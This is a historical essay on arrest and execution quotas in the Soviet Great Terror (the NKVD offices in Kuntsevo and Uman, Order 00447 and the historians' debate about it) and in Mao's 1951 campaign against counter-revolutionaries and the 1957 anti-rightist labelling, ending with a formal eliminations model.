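Kuntsevo was a district on the western edge of Moscow with a needle factory, collective farms and the country houses of Soviet leaders, including Stalin's. Aleksandr Vatlin and Natalia Musienko reconstructed the work of its NKVD office in another chapter of McLoughlin and McDermott's collection. Vatlin later wrote a book on the district, published in English as *Agents of Terror*. According to Nérard's (2004) review, *Aleksandr Jur'evič Vatlin, Terror rajonnogo masštaba*, the book draws on nearly 560 victims' files and on the files of the officers who were later prosecuted.

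Lieutenant Kuznetsov ran the office with his assistant, Sergeant Karetnikov. They had built cells in the cellar and commandeered lorries before the operation began. By 1938 they were demanding 45 to 50 completed cases a week, according to the investigator who later prepared the case against Karetnikov. To reach that figure they used people with no police experience, including a man from the local fire brigade, who countersigned interrogation records. The NKVD chief of another district near Moscow wanted at least one case a day from every officer. He also said that the chief in Pushkino had gone straight to prison for refusing to carry out mass arrests. Whether or not this was true, it warned his listeners that they might be imprisoned if they refused.

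Zakovsky gave each department of the Moscow NKVD a quota of 1,000 to 1,200 cases a month. Because of these quotas, officers could be short of people even in the national operations, for which the central authorities set no regional limits.

One Kuntsevo case involved the Feyerherds, German brothers and sisters who had moved to the Soviet Union after Hitler took power. Some of them lived in the village of Sukovo, near an airfield. Bertha Feyerherd could not get work because she had no Soviet passport, so in January 1938 she went to the German embassy to ask for a visa to go home. The NKVD arrested her the next day, and then arrested her sister Lydia because of something Bertha had said. When an interrogator asked Lydia about the airfield, she said that she had seen the aeroplanes on family walks but had never gone in. In the final charges, officers claimed that the sisters had befriended inexperienced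 airmen and extracted secrets from them.

The officers got more names from the sisters' statements. On the night of 13 March they arrested eight people, none of them Russian, as a "nationalistic espionage group". The supposed leader was Arthur Gohlke, a former communist deputy in the Prussian parliament. He had managed a country house nearby for the Comintern, the international organisation of communist parties, until it dismissed him because the NKVD had arrested his colleagues. The others included a lorry driver, two cooks, a book-keeper, a fireman and some pensioners.

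None of them had access to state secrets, so the officers made up offences to suit each person's past job. They accused the driver of reporting to Berlin on the condition of Moscow's roads, and the cooks of planning to start a rebellion when war came. Vera Kolbuta, a Polish woman, had no such job. The officers added her to the group because they had run out of Germans, and made her confess to walking around the district and scattering weed seeds on a collective farm.

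Gohlke's former staff knew nothing of any spying, but they signed a statement the interrogator had written, which said that he had run the house on fascist lines. It was true that he had banned drinking at work and locked drunken employees in overnight to sober up. Tsyganov, a former law student who had joined the NKVD a few months earlier, finished the indictment within the month. The NKVD shot Gohlke, two of the Feyerherd brothers and another man, and sent the remaining defendants to camps.

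In the same weeks the officers were building a second conspiracy case around Sergei Muralov, who had headed the district's executive committee and shared a surname with a well-known supporter of Trotsky. A commission had already blamed poor harvests on "alien" officials in the district, and the officers used its list of names as the membership list of Muralov's supposed organisation. One officer obtained twelve confessions from these people by the end of March. Muralov also named the local party secretary, but Karetnikov kept that name out of the record, so being named in a forced confession did not automatically lead to arrest.

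Vatlin and Musienko estimate that the NKVD arrested at least 500 residents of Kuntsevo in 1937 and 1938. Kuznetsov spoke of more than 1,000 cases, but his figure may include people from outside the district.

### Uman: a room for confessions

An NKVD group based in Uman, a Ukrainian town about 180 kilometres south of Kiev, covered between 12 and 18 districts. It had about 70 people, including some 40 cadets from a police school. Lynne Viola's *The Case of Uman’ Regional NKVD Office* (2015) draws on the records of three trials of the group's members. The local prison had room for at most 450 people but held about 2,500 at the height of the terror. Each prisoner needed a set of papers, including a signed confession.

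Officials in Kiev wanted 1,000 arrests in the Polish operation alone, and Solomon Borisov, the head of the group, had to report his progress by telephone every day. His officers once took prisoners from another district to fill their own allotment. Reikhman, a senior official from Kiev, threatened Borisov with arrest for being too soft, and shouted at the office's party organiser until he cried.

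Several of Borisov's policemen could barely write. Aleksandr Tomin, who directed much of the investigation, put some of them to work in Room 21, which the staff called the laboratory. Grigory Petrov, a rural police chief, had 20 or 30 prisoners brought in at a time. He had a list of what each was to confess, who had recruited him and whom he had recruited. Petrov asked those ready to write to raise their hands, and passed them to better-educated colleagues, who composed the statements. He beat the others, made them beat one another or kept them standing for days. In court he called himself an investigator "with a fist", as opposed to those with a pen.

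Petrov said that nobody had told him to beat prisoners, only to deliver 100 confessions a day. At that rate he could have processed all 2,500 prisoners in 25 days. Viola dates the room to November and early December 1937, but two men described being taken there in April 1938. One of them, Daniil Delikatny, had chaired a village council. He said that two alleged kulaks, facing charges themselves, had accused him and the other village leaders of plotting a revolt. He stood for five days and signed a confession after a beating on the sixth. Another prisoner, Dmitry Dubinyak, refused to sign and eventually went free.

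Officers also had private reasons to keep the work going. The head of the execution team, Abramovich, took 42,485 roubles from people about to be shot and shared some of it with his men. When the electricity failed during the executions one night in December, an officer asked the driver to take him to the power station, but the driver delayed because he did not want to miss his share. In Serpukhov, south of Moscow, an anonymous letter accused an officer of buying a motorcycle from a photographer and then having the man arrested instead of paying.

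Almost everything known about Uman and much of what is known about Kuntsevo comes from officers on trial, who blamed their superiors and one another, and from investigators who wanted convictions. Nérard warns that such files are bound to give an especially dark picture. However, other witnesses confirmed most of what Borisov said about the pressure from Kiev.

### Easy targets, false labels and invented guilt

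The kulaks of Pirochi were easy targets because their kulak origin was real and Yezhov had listed returned kulaks first among the people to be arrested. Officers had to invent only the conspiracy. In Kuntsevo, officers had to invent much more about a cook of German origin, who had done nothing that resembled spying.

Some officers combined the two methods by arresting easy targets and relabeling them. In February 1938 the Sverdlovsk NKVD chief, Dmitriev, complained to Yezhov that Moscow was slow to approve his lists of condemned Poles and Latvians. Frinovsky, whose office had caused the delay, checked the lists and found that nearly all the prisoners were former kulaks. Nikita Petrov and Arsenii Roginskii report the episode in McLoughlin and McDermott, and also give the nationality of people sentenced across the country later that year.

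| Operation | People counted | Of the named nationality | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, Sverdlovsk, arrests to February 1938 | 4,218 | 390 | 9% |
| Latvian, Sverdlovsk, arrests to February 1938 | 237 | 12 | 5% |
| Polish, whole country, sentences September to November 1938 | 36,768 | 20,147 | 55% |

These shares measure precision only in a narrow sense, because being Polish was not evidence of spying, and the Polish operation also covered other people with links to Poland. Estimates of the share of Germans in the German operation range from a little over a third to two-thirds, the figure Hans Schafranek and Musienko give in the same collection. The higher estimate fits better with their figure of 40,000 ethnic Germans sentenced in all the national operations, since few of those Germans would have been sentenced in the Polish or Latvian operations.

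Across all the mass operations, workers and peasants made up 57 per cent of the victims in Moscow and Leningrad, 64 per cent in Kalinin and Tomsk and 74 per cent in Novgorod. On their own, these figures do not show that officers ignored the order, because a returned kulak might well be working on a farm or in a factory. But some officers in Ukraine evidently thought the mix of victims would look bad. Commanders in Donetsk made their staff move workers and collective farmers into the column for former kulaks, and commanders in Vinnitsa moved such victims into the column for supporters of the old regime.

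In August and September 1937, nearly all the people shot at Butovo were Soviet-born villagers and workers, including priests, believers and pensioners. In the final months, about 90 per cent were foreigners, chiefly Latvians, Poles and Germans. A third of the 20,765 people shot there in the whole period faced a criminal charge. They may have matched the order most closely, though the charge could be as slight as Trifonov's.

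### What Moscow could learn from the files

A confession is evidence of guilt only if guilty people are more likely to sign than innocent ones. If 98 per cent of both groups sign, a confession is almost no help in telling them apart. NKVD investigators who later reviewed what happened in Uman found that almost every prisoner there had confessed.

The written confessions did not show how officers had obtained them. Some officers made prisoners sign blank pages and later typed the confession above the signature. In Chelyabinsk, eleven typists copied a model confession, and the interrogator filled in the prisoner's details and made small changes to the alleged spying. Officers called this the "spare parts" section.

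Moscow's troika often handled 500 cases in a night. If it sat for eight hours, it spent just under a minute on each. Its chairman, Semenov, admitted he had no time to read even the short summaries.

Moscow also collected very little information that could have exposed the problem. According to Petrov and Roginskii, until May 1938 it asked how many people each region had arrested and condemned, which category of enemy they belonged to, and which police register or industry they came from. It did not ask for their nationality, even in operations directed at particular nationalities. Frinovsky discovered the false Poles of Sverdlovsk only because Dmitriev had complained about him. Frinovsky had refused to approve the lists, but by November the region had still sentenced 5,988 people in the Polish operation, 3,794 of them to death.

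Other warnings did reach the capital. In October 1937 an NKVD man in Kuibyshev, on the Volga, wrote to Yezhov about malfunctioning troikas and unburied bodies, according to a summary in the Bukovsky Archive's *1937 to 1952*. In June 1938 a prisoner from Uman, Ivan Kondratko, told the NKVD in Moscow that his interrogator had sat him on the end of a high bench and knocked it away.

Borisov testified that Yezhov's deputy Frinovsky and the head of the Ukrainian NKVD visited Uman one December, complained about how the office worked and beat a prisoner. He recalled them saying that noise from an investigator's room was the sign of a good worker. Borisov was defending himself in court, but if he was right, both men knew firsthand how Uman got its confessions.

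### The decree of 17 November 1938 and the later reviews

In the autumn of 1938 the special troikas that had taken over the backlog of cases from the national operations reviewed the cases of almost 108,000 people in about two months and released 137. Moscow ordered a halt to executions from 15 November, but some regions went on executing prisoners who had already been sentenced. Two days later Stalin and Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, signed a decree that ended the mass operations. It abolished the troikas and again required a prosecutor's approval for arrests.

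In a decree, Stalin and Molotov criticised the NKVD for neglecting intelligence work in favour of simplified investigations and for keeping to quotas in mass arrests. Yezhov had ordered both practices with the Politburo's approval, but Stalin and Molotov blamed enemies who, they said, had got into the NKVD and the prosecutors' offices, arrested innocent people and falsified evidence. They still counted the destruction of Polish, German, Latvian and other spies as an achievement. The government never published the decree, but NKVD staff discussed it at special meetings, as Marc Junge (2015) notes in *The Scapegoats Stand Against*, a study of officers tried in the Ukrainian port of Nikolaev.

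Military courts prosecuted almost 1,000 NKVD officers, according to the publisher's description of Viola's *Stalinist Perpetrators on Trial* (2017). In Uman, Borisov and Petrov received suspended sentences at their second trial. The Supreme Court's military board sent the case back, and at a third trial in 1941, Borisov received eight years and Petrov five. The tribunal ignored the evidence about Kiev's part. In Kuntsevo, the NKVD had arrested Kuznetsov and Karetnikov in July 1938, before the decree, and accused them of belonging to a Trotskyist conspiracy, the kind of charge the two men had used against Muralov.

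Reviews of the victims' cases did less for them at first. Investigators dropped the spying and sabotage charges against Muralov, but they made witnesses confirm that he had mismanaged the collective farms, and he went to the Kolyma camps in the far north-east. After Lydia Feyerherd's case was reviewed, the NKVD handed her over to the Gestapo in December 1939. Many of the victims were not cleared until the 1950s, when KGB officers reviewing such cases used the interrogators' own statements as evidence.

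In Nikolaev, a suspect's chances depended heavily on which court received his case. After a fire at a shipyard in August 1938, the NKVD sent the eight main suspects to a military tribunal, which kept postponing the trial, and three lesser ones to a special troika. The troika condemned the three on 26 October, and executioners shot them at once. By the following spring, some of the men arrested over the fire were free. The officers who had investigated them then produced reports from three informers that the released men were plotting again. Prosecutors concluded that the officers had forced the informers to invent this plot too, to justify the original arrests. In March 1941 a tribunal sentenced the former regional chief and one of the officers to death, and two others to ten and eight years.

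## Execution ratios and percentage targets in Mao's campaigns, 1950 to 1958

The Chinese Communist Party won the civil war in 1949 but still faced armed resistance in many districts. At first its leaders tried to restrain the killing, because activists had beaten many people to death during the land reform of 1947 and 1948. But in a directive of 10 October 1950, just after deciding to fight in Korea, they accused officials of excessive leniency and began the Campaign to Suppress Counterrevolutionaries. Targets included agents of the defeated Nationalist government, bandits, secret society leaders and "local bullies", people who had dominated their villages under the old order. Mao told Luo Ruiqing, the minister of public security, that the war in Korea had given them an opportunity they would never have again.

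Many officials hesitated, because city governments wanted businesses to recover and pay taxes, and experienced officials remembered that the party had often demanded harshness and then blamed them for it. Early in 1951 Mao began sending them numerical targets. *Reconsidering the campaign to suppress counterrevolutionaries* (Tom, 2011) summarises an archival study by the historian Yang Kuisong in *The China Quarterly*, and reports that Mao praised Guangdong for executing more than 3,700 people and proposed a target of 8,000 or 9,000 for the year.

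*Mao Zedong and the Third National Security Conference* (Yin 2021), by a former police official from Anhui province, quotes a telegram that Mao sent to Shanghai and Nanjing in mid-February. Shanghai had arrested more than 20,000 people and executed just over 200, and Mao asked for at least 3,000 executions during 1951. Nanjing planned to execute another 1,500, but Mao thought the number should be above 2,000.

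### One person in a thousand

The Politburo met with other senior officials from 14 to 18 February and settled on a ratio of one execution for every thousand people. The regions were to carry out about half of these executions and then decide how to proceed. Only officials at provincial level and above knew the ratio, which they converted into whole numbers for the prefectures and counties below them.

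Historians have found no document explaining the choice of one in a thousand. Mao had used the same fraction in 1926, when he estimated that big landlords and their families made up 320,000 of China's 320 million rural people. He gave no source for that estimate, and nothing proves that he had it in mind 25 years later. The Vietnamese communists adopted one in a thousand for executions in their land reform in 1953. The two countries are unlikely to have had the same share of dangerous enemies, so the ratio was probably a convenient round number.

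Mao did not apply the ratio evenly. He wanted 3,000 executions in Shanghai, a city of six million, or 0.5 per thousand. He gave Nanjing's population as 500,000, which makes 2,000 executions there 4 per thousand. Zuo Ci (2020), in a Chinese-language study of the execution ratios, puts Nanjing's population at about 960,000, which still makes the rate about 2 per thousand.

A ratio allowed officials to calculate how many people to execute before identifying them. Hubei province had executed about 8,000 people by 15 February. Its party committee planned another 7,000 executions by the middle of the year and 10,000 more by the end of land reform in 1952, for a total of 25,000, or one per thousand people. Some of the last 10,000 were to be identified through investigations and registrations that had not yet taken place.

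Officials in Mianyang, a prefecture in Sichuan, received the Politburo's instructions on 12 March. They had already executed 2,250 people in ten counties, about 0.8 per thousand. They planned 1,950 more executions by 15 April and divided them among the counties. Four of the counties had to execute more people in a month than they had in the previous ten weeks. The plan would bring the total to 4,200 in a population of 2.8 million, or about 1.5 per thousand, well above the national ratio.

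### How officials met their numbers

In Pi county, also in Sichuan, court officials said that they had already killed 178 bandits and bullies and asked where they could find many more. Zuo writes that they feared both failing to complete the task and having to answer for a wrongful execution. Some county officials in Guizhou, in the south-west, kept the documents authorising executions in case anyone later called them to account. Officials in Guizhou's Kaiyang district reported eight executions, but one of the eight had died fourteen years earlier, and three had run away after seeing the execution notices.

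Officials in Hongdong county, Shanxi province, had scheduled eighteen executions for 18 March. To make up the number, they included five villagers from landlord or rich-peasant families whom they had falsely accused of murder. A visiting provincial inspector became suspicious, reinvestigated the case and saved all five. Zhou's *Violence in Revolutionary China*, a study based on party archives, describes places where officials killed too fast to establish who was a counter-revolutionary. They later invented the victims' crimes, and often their names, to pass inspection.

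Former Nationalist officials were easier to find. In Guizhou the new authorities executed all 81 men who had been county magistrates under the Nationalists. Some had changed sides or surrendered, and the new government had given a few of them jobs.

Few checks on executions remained. The October directive had required high-level approval for death sentences, but in February Mao let prefectures approve some of them, and many prefectures passed the power down to counties. Officials in Tongcheng county, Anhui, still sent sixteen cases to the prefecture, which rejected all of them. The county's police officials assumed the reply was an approval, left the envelope unopened and had all sixteen shot. Reviewers later found that eleven of them should never have been arrested.

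Executions also helped local officials with their other work. In one town in Pi county, landlords had been returning four or five million yuan (old currency) a day in tenants' deposits. After officials publicly shot two landlords, the daily sum rose to 12 or 13 million. According to Tom's summary of Yang, Mao wanted the campaign to mobilise ordinary people as well as remove enemies. Even executing a harmless landlord could help mobilise people.

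### The ratio as a brake

By April some officials were asking for much higher ratios. Guizhou's party committee wanted 3 per thousand, and Liuzhou prefecture, in Guangxi, wanted 5. On 20 April Mao replied that Liuzhou was obviously wrong and that Guizhou was asking for too many. He allowed the East, Central South and Southwest regions to exceed one per thousand, but not by much. On 30 April he set a stricter maximum of one per thousand in the countryside and a lower figure in cities. He thought 1,400 executions would be enough for Beijing, which had two million people.

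Mao said he wanted to limit executions because too many would lose the party public sympathy and labour. When officials in the Southwest planned to kill another 60,000 prisoners, he suggested killing about 30,000 and putting the rest to work on roads, dams and farmland. He did not claim that the prisoners he wanted to spare were innocent. He also made exceptions. When Guizhou asked to execute 22,000 to 25,000 more people, he allowed a little over 10,000, although he calculated that this took the province past 2 per thousand.

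Officials in eastern Sichuan had to return the power to approve executions to higher authorities by 15 April. They executed 6,000 people in the last six days before the deadline. In mid-April, Central South regional leaders told four provinces to stop mass executions, but officials there executed more than 50,000 people between late April and mid-May, mostly without the required approval.

Mao ordered Luo to call the country's security chiefs to Beijing at once. When Luo said they were busy with the campaign, Mao answered that this was why they had to meet. The conference, from 10 to 15 May, suspended most arrests and executions for four months and returned the approval of death sentences to the provinces. It also adopted a new punishment, a death sentence suspended for two years while the prisoner did forced labour. In *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Mao applied this punishment to counter-revolutionaries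 found inside the party, the army and other institutions. He expected officials to execute only 10 to 20 per cent of those they sentenced to death.

Luo reported results for thirty provinces, excluding the north-east. Sixteen were still below one execution per thousand people, eight had reached at least one but fewer than two, and six had reached two or more. The table compares the ratios leaders set with those officials requested, planned or carried out.

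| | Executions per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| National ratio, February 1951 | 1 (about half of it first) |
| Mianyang, planned in March 1951 | 1.5 |
| Liuzhou, requested by April 1951 | 5 |
| Guizhou, requested by April 1951 | 3 |
| East China, carried out by end of April 1951 | 0.78 |
| Central South, carried out by early May 1951 | nearly 1.5 |
| Maximum for the countryside, May 1951 | 1 |
| Guideline for cities, May 1951 | 0.5 |
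| Fujian, whole campaign | about 2.5 |
| Whole country, whole campaign | 1.2 to 1.4 |

The killing slowed after May but did not stop. Shanghai executed 284 people on 15 June, during the supposed pause. For October 1951 to the end of 1952, the leadership replaced the ratio with a national figure of 100,000 executions, and some security chiefs complained that this was too few. Peng Zhen, the mayor of Beijing, told them that before the campaign they would have found it hard to execute 100,000 people. Yin's totals imply about 169,000 executions between October 1951 and the end of 1953, and a higher estimate is 220,000 or more by early 1953.

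In January 1954 a deputy minister, Xu Zirong, reported 712,000 executions and 1.29 million people imprisoned in the whole campaign. About three-quarters of the executions took place before October 1951. Zhou notes that Yang and another historian, Frank Dikötter, believe the true number was higher.

Only scattered evidence exists of how many victims fitted the party's own definition. In Hubei, officials checked 382 executions in 88 townships and decided that 63 of the victims, or 16 per cent, had not deserved death. Tom reports that reviewers later exonerated 79 per cent of those convicted, but does not say which cases they examined.

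### Five per cent of a workplace

The party kept using percentages in its later campaigns. In 1952 it expected localities to identify 5 per cent of a group as "tigers", its name for corrupt officials. A purge of state institutions that began in 1955 also had an initial figure of 5 per cent, which the leadership later cut to 1 or 2 per cent.

In the spring of 1957 Mao invited intellectuals and others to criticise the party. The criticism was harsher than he had expected, and in June he turned on the critics, calling them rightists. His estimates of their number varied. In one, he classed 20 per cent of the roughly five million intellectuals outside the party as leftists, 70 per cent as in the middle and 10 per cent as rightists. Accounts of the campaign usually say that a workplace had to label about 5 per cent of its people as rightists.

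An estimate for a whole group is a poor guide to any one office or class. But a party secretary who found no rightists came under suspicion himself, so it was safest to report roughly the expected share. At Shandong University, officials told the 105 students of Chinese who had entered in 1956 that their year had to supply seven rightists. They collected material on ten students and eventually labelled eight. One of the eight was not labelled until 1958, and a classmate in the party told him privately that the quota had not been met. That quota probably applied to the university as a whole. He thought the other two of the ten had escaped because it was full by then.

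Colleagues and classmates did much of the political sorting. Wu (2019) describes in *“Leftists,” “Moderates,” and “Rightists”* how the party classified students by their politics and divided even the moderates into left-leaning, average and right-leaning groups. If officials needed more rightists, they could look first at the right-leaning moderates. In some workplaces people volunteered for the label, and others became known as "bathroom rightists", supposedly because their colleagues had chosen them while they were out of the room.

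The share of people whom universities labelled rightists varied. According to Wang Youqin, who has studied the campaign's victims, Beijing Agricultural University labelled 4.7 per cent of its students but 13.4 per cent of its professors and associate professors. Peking University had labelled 699 people by the end of January 1958, after a three-month drive to find rightists it had missed, and later added 17 more.

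Provincial leaders who had worked underground in Nationalist areas before 1949 tended to label more people than Red Army veterans did. Mao trusted the former underground workers less, so they had more reason to prove their loyalty.

The Soviet leadership gave its regions absolute numbers, whereas Chinese officials could apply a percentage to a unit of any size. Applying the same percentage to every unit caused errors even if the overall estimate was right. Suppose that two departments have 100 people each, and one has ten rightists while the other has none. An estimate of 5 per cent is right for the two together, but if each department labels five people, at most five of the ten labels can be correct, and at least five rightists are missed.

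The NKVD relied mostly on files and forced confessions. People in a Chinese workplace had often heard the suspect's remarks themselves, so they had less need to invent evidence. But any of them could be given the same label, which gave each an interest in seeing someone else fill the quota.

### The withdrawal of the labels

By the official count, the party labelled 552,877 people as rightists. Their punishments ranged from demotion to years of forced labour. From 1959 the party lifted some labels as a reward for good behaviour, without admitting that they had been wrong. After Mao's death it reviewed the cases and withdrew nearly all the labels as mistakes, upholding only 96. Taken literally, this means that about one label in 5,800 was correct.

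Few campaigns of repression have had such a large official review, but its results are a poor measure of the campaign's precision. The reviewers worked for the party that had attached the labels, and its leaders had their own political aims. Deng Xiaoping, the most powerful leader by then, had coordinated the original campaign. In its 1981 resolution on its own history, the party called the counterattack on the rightists necessary but "far too broad", a position that would have been hard to defend if every label had been withdrawn.

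The standard had also changed. Many of the people labelled in 1957 really had criticised collective farming or the arbitrary behaviour of officials, but such criticism was much less dangerous by the end of the 1970s, so a reviewer could clear someone who had said exactly what his accusers reported. Mao's officials may have chosen fairly accurately if he wanted to silence likely critics, but they chose very badly if he wanted to find organised enemies of the state. The reviews do not show which he wanted, and they could not count the critics who had kept quiet and escaped being labelled.

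The Shandong student's case is better evidence of the quota's effect. His university did not label him a rightist in the first round in 1957. It labelled him in 1958 and, if his classmate was right, did so because it had too few rightists to meet its quota.

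## What the opened Soviet archives changed: local distortion or obedience to Stalin

The Soviet state kept Order 00447 and its limits secret for more than half a century. Until the archives began to open in the early 1990s, many people associated the Great Terror only with Stalin's destruction of the party elite. The new records lowered the highest estimates of the number of victims and showed that most victims were ordinary people caught in the mass operations. Khlevniuk cites a count of 1.7 million arrests and 740,000 death sentences between October 1936 and November 1938, about 8.5 per cent above the official figures.

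Historians could now also ask whether regional officials had pushed the number of death sentences beyond what Stalin wanted or had been obeying him. Troikas passed 5.1 times as many death sentences under Order 00447 as the original limits allowed. Historians can't settle the question from those limits, because Stalin had asked the regions for figures before he approved any, so regional officials had helped set the limits.

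### Getty's case for regional pressure

The American historian J. Arch Getty has long opposed the view that Stalin and his circle consciously directed the whole terror. King and Bulaitis (2015), in *Reviews*, list power struggles between central and local leaders among his main themes. Getty argues that regional party secretaries had a motive for mass terror and enough influence to pressure Stalin into it.

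Getty argues that the regional secretaries wanted the mass operations because they feared elections. The 1936 constitution gave the vote back to kulaks and others who had lost it, and Getty believes that Stalin also meant to allow several candidates for each seat, to weaken secretaries who had become too powerful. A secretary whose region was full of returned kulaks would have faced voters with good reason to hate him. Getty concludes that the secretaries made Stalin drop the contested elections and approve the mass operations, which would rid them of potential opponents.

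Some of this is well documented. At a meeting in February and March 1937, the party's Central Committee criticised regional leaders for appointing people to their committees instead of electing them, and called for secret ballots. On 20 March Stalin telegraphed the Ukrainian leadership to hold all elections by secret vote. Getty writes, in a note to the telegram in the Stalin Digital Archive, that party secretaries were not pleased. At the February–March meeting, Robert Eikhe, the party leader in Western Siberia, warned of "inveterate enemies" among the kulaks exiled there.

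These were elections inside the party, however, and Getty's argument depends on the elections to the Soviet parliament. Khlevniuk replies that nobody has found evidence that Stalin intended a real contest for those seats. He may be overstating this. Papkov, who studied the 1937 election campaign in Siberia, found that relatively free nomination of candidates had begun before the leadership stopped it. He attributes the reversal to fear of losing control of the vote and to growing discontent in the party apparatus. His findings support Getty on the elections, but they do not show that discontented officials could make Stalin start a campaign of mass killing.

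Getty's most direct evidence comes from Western Siberia. On 28 June 1937, four days before the national decision on "anti-Soviet elements", the Politburo set up a troika there to pass death sentences on supposed rebels among the exiled kulaks. Eikhe had asked Moscow to approve the operation, so the initiative seemed to come from the region. Yezhov also wrote in Order 00447 that its limits were based on data from the republican and regional NKVD chiefs.

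Getty also sees the limits as a sign that the centre feared losing control of the killing. Moscow cut Western Siberia's proposed executions by more than half, much as it had refused higher figures in early 1930. The cut suggests that Stalin did not simply want as many deaths as possible. But he might have made it to ensure that each increase needed his approval, and Moscow later agreed to most of the increases that regions requested.

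### Where Khlevniuk's reply succeeds

Khlevniuk's most convincing argument is that the secretaries could not have forced Stalin to do anything. By July 1937, 24 of the 58 first secretaries of republics and regions had lost their posts, and most of them were arrested and shot. Eleven more lost their posts in July, and almost all the rest did by the end of the year.

Getty devotes a chapter to one of these secretaries, Anton Vainov of Yaroslavl, to show how he surrounded himself with loyal subordinates. Stalin criticised Vainov fairly mildly in March 1937. By May Vainov had lost nearly all his duties, and in June the NKVD arrested him. He was shot soon afterwards. His network could not protect him for four months, so it is hard to see how such networks let secretaries dictate policy to Stalin.

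Khlevniuk also has a better explanation of events in Western Siberia. On 2 June Yezhov's deputy told Mironov, the NKVD chief there, to pursue a large underground network, and said the matter was very important to Yezhov. Mironov sent back fabricated material, which Yezhov passed to Stalin. Eikhe made his formal request only after this. In *Regional Influences on the Formulation and Implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (2010), the economist Michael Ellman also warns against treating Mironov's report as "a purely regional initiative".

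The two historians also disagree about the threat of war. Getty argues that nothing alarming happened abroad for months before or after the operation began, and that Order 00447 does not mention a foreign danger. Khlevniuk points to the Spanish civil war, the pact between Germany and Japan, and Japan's attack on China on 7 July 1937, the week the regions were sending in their figures. On 2 June Stalin had told his military council that conspirators wanted to turn the Soviet Union into "a second Spain". The orders for the national operations, which Getty leaves out, openly targeted foreign agents.

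Getty quotes a letter that the fallen Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin wrote to Stalin from prison, in which Bukharin linked the purge to a "transition to democracy". Khlevniuk shows that Getty left out the other half of the sentence, where Bukharin also linked the purge to the approach of war. The full sentence gives each historian some support, though Bukharin was guessing at Stalin's reasons.

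Other historians, including Wendy Goldman and William Chase, have looked for pressure from further down, among workers and party members who denounced one another, but Khlevniuk presents strong evidence against this. Researchers found denunciations in fewer than 0.5 per cent of the cases they studied in the Tomsk archive. Late in 1937 Yezhov asked the regions to report conspiracies that workers or collective farmers had helped to expose, and the NKVD chief in Omsk answered that there were none. Officers did not need volunteer informers because they had card files and forced confessions.

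Khlevniuk is less persuasive when he says that Getty never explains how mass operations would have protected the secretaries at an election. One fairly obvious way was to shoot or imprison hostile voters and frighten the others. More importantly, although the secretaries' fall shows that they could not coerce Stalin, they may still have misled him. Khlevniuk himself describes terrified officials trying to save their lives by demonstrating devotion, and such officials had a strong motive to report more enemies than they had found.

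### How much of the killing Stalin approved

Jansen and Petrov reject the idea that the NKVD had escaped the party's control, and their strongest evidence is the record of who approved the execution limits. The Politburo's original limits and later increases allowed for 226,450 executions, or 59 per cent of the death sentences the troikas passed under Order 00447. Increases that the NKVD approved by itself cover another 34 per cent, so the dispute over Stalin's consent is mainly about these sentences. About 8 per cent had no recorded approval.

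Jansen and Petrov think Stalin probably agreed to those too, in a note on a regional request or in conversation with Yezhov. They cite Krasnoyarsk, where he and Molotov allowed another 6,600 executions. They also quote a September 1937 telegram to the party leader in the Far East, who seems to have doubted some arrests. Stalin told him that Yezhov's arrest orders there were "usually" made with the Central Committee's approval. This evidence is indirect, and Stalin's papers in the Presidential Archive were still closed to Jansen and Petrov when they wrote.

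Gregory and colleagues count fifteen meetings between Stalin and Yezhov from 4 to 29 July 1937, while the NKVD was preparing the order. Under interrogation after his arrest, Yezhov said he had kept Stalin informed of what the NKVD was doing. His deputy, Frinovsky, also under interrogation, said Yezhov had deceived the party on matters large and small. Yezhov had an interest in sharing responsibility with Stalin, while Frinovsky had an interest in leaving all of it with Yezhov.

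The regional chiefs almost certainly understood what Moscow wanted. Gregory points out in *Lenin's Brain* that the order set out the killings without euphemism, unlike Nazi documents in which "emigration" meant extermination.

Local leaders had more freedom in the purge of the party itself, which Jansen and Petrov treat as a separate process. Mironov complained to Yezhov that Eikhe was ordering the arrest of party members in Siberia's coalfields, mostly without evidence, which meant the NKVD would have to release them or invent cases. Yezhov told him to follow Eikhe's instructions. In Kuibyshev, according to a report that Stalin received in 1938, the NKVD had put up some resistance to arbitrary arrests by the party committee. Regional party leaders could push terror further than the local police thought justified, but Moscow backed Eikhe in the Siberian case, and neither case concerned the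 troikas' limits.

Ellman takes a position between Getty and Khlevniuk. He finds that the regions influenced the choice of target groups, the first limits, the extended deadlines, the final totals and the selection of actual victims, and that some of the terror was unauthorised. He concludes that the regions played a "significant, but subordinate" part. According to Khlevniuk's summary, Ellman also thinks that Stalin's relations with the regions, which his own instructions had shaped, strengthened his commitment to the terror. Ellman's account fits the evidence better than a contest between equals does. Stalin could refuse a request, remove the man who made it and end the whole operation, but he depended on the regions to tell him how many enemies there were.

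Moscow's behaviour in 1930 suggests that it could have checked the choice of victims more closely in 1937 and 1938. The plan in 1930 was to dispossess 3 to 5 per cent of peasant households, but in some regions officials reached 15 per cent by including middle peasants. The Politburo warned that such mistakes would make it harder to collectivise agriculture, and the OGPU examined tax documents from peasants who said they were not kulaks. By contrast, relatives of people arrested in 1937 and 1938 sent the Soviet prosecutor's office 50,000 to 60,000 letters a month, and nobody set up a special commission to assess them. Stalin seems to have thought that mistakes in 1937 would do him little harm, whereas those in 1930 had threatened collectivisation, which he wanted.

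The growth in the number of executions was therefore mostly a result of policy. It is harder to judge whether the choice of victims followed Stalin's wishes, because he approved executions by the thousand and officers filled these limits with people whose names he never saw. An officer who shot a harmless cook to complete his limit was departing from Stalin's wishes only if Stalin objected to killing harmless people for that purpose.

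### A model in which the ruler accepts the deaths of innocent people

Gregory and colleagues argue that a ruler might not mind. They wanted an explanation of Stalin's campaigns that did not depend on insanity, and proposed what they call an eliminations model. Democratic politicians adjust their policies to the voters, but a brutal dictator can adjust the population by killing, imprisoning or exiling his opponents. In their notation, α is the share of enemies in the population, θ the largest share the ruler can tolerate, and ρ the accuracy of the police. If he removes a fraction m of the population with precision P, the share of enemies among the people who remain is (α − Pm) / (1 − m). Setting this equal to θ gives the fraction he should remove:

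m* = (α − θ) / (ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α)) − θ).

Suppose that 3 per cent of the population are enemies and the ruler can tolerate 2 per cent. The table gives the results for a population of 100,000, which starts with 3,000 enemies.

| Accuracy (ρ) | Precision | Share of population removed | Enemies removed | Harmless people removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11.0% | 11.1% | 1,222 | 9,878 |
| 0.9 | 21.8% | 5.1% | 1,101 | 3,956 |
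| 0.99 | 75.4% | 1.4% | 1,027 | 336 |

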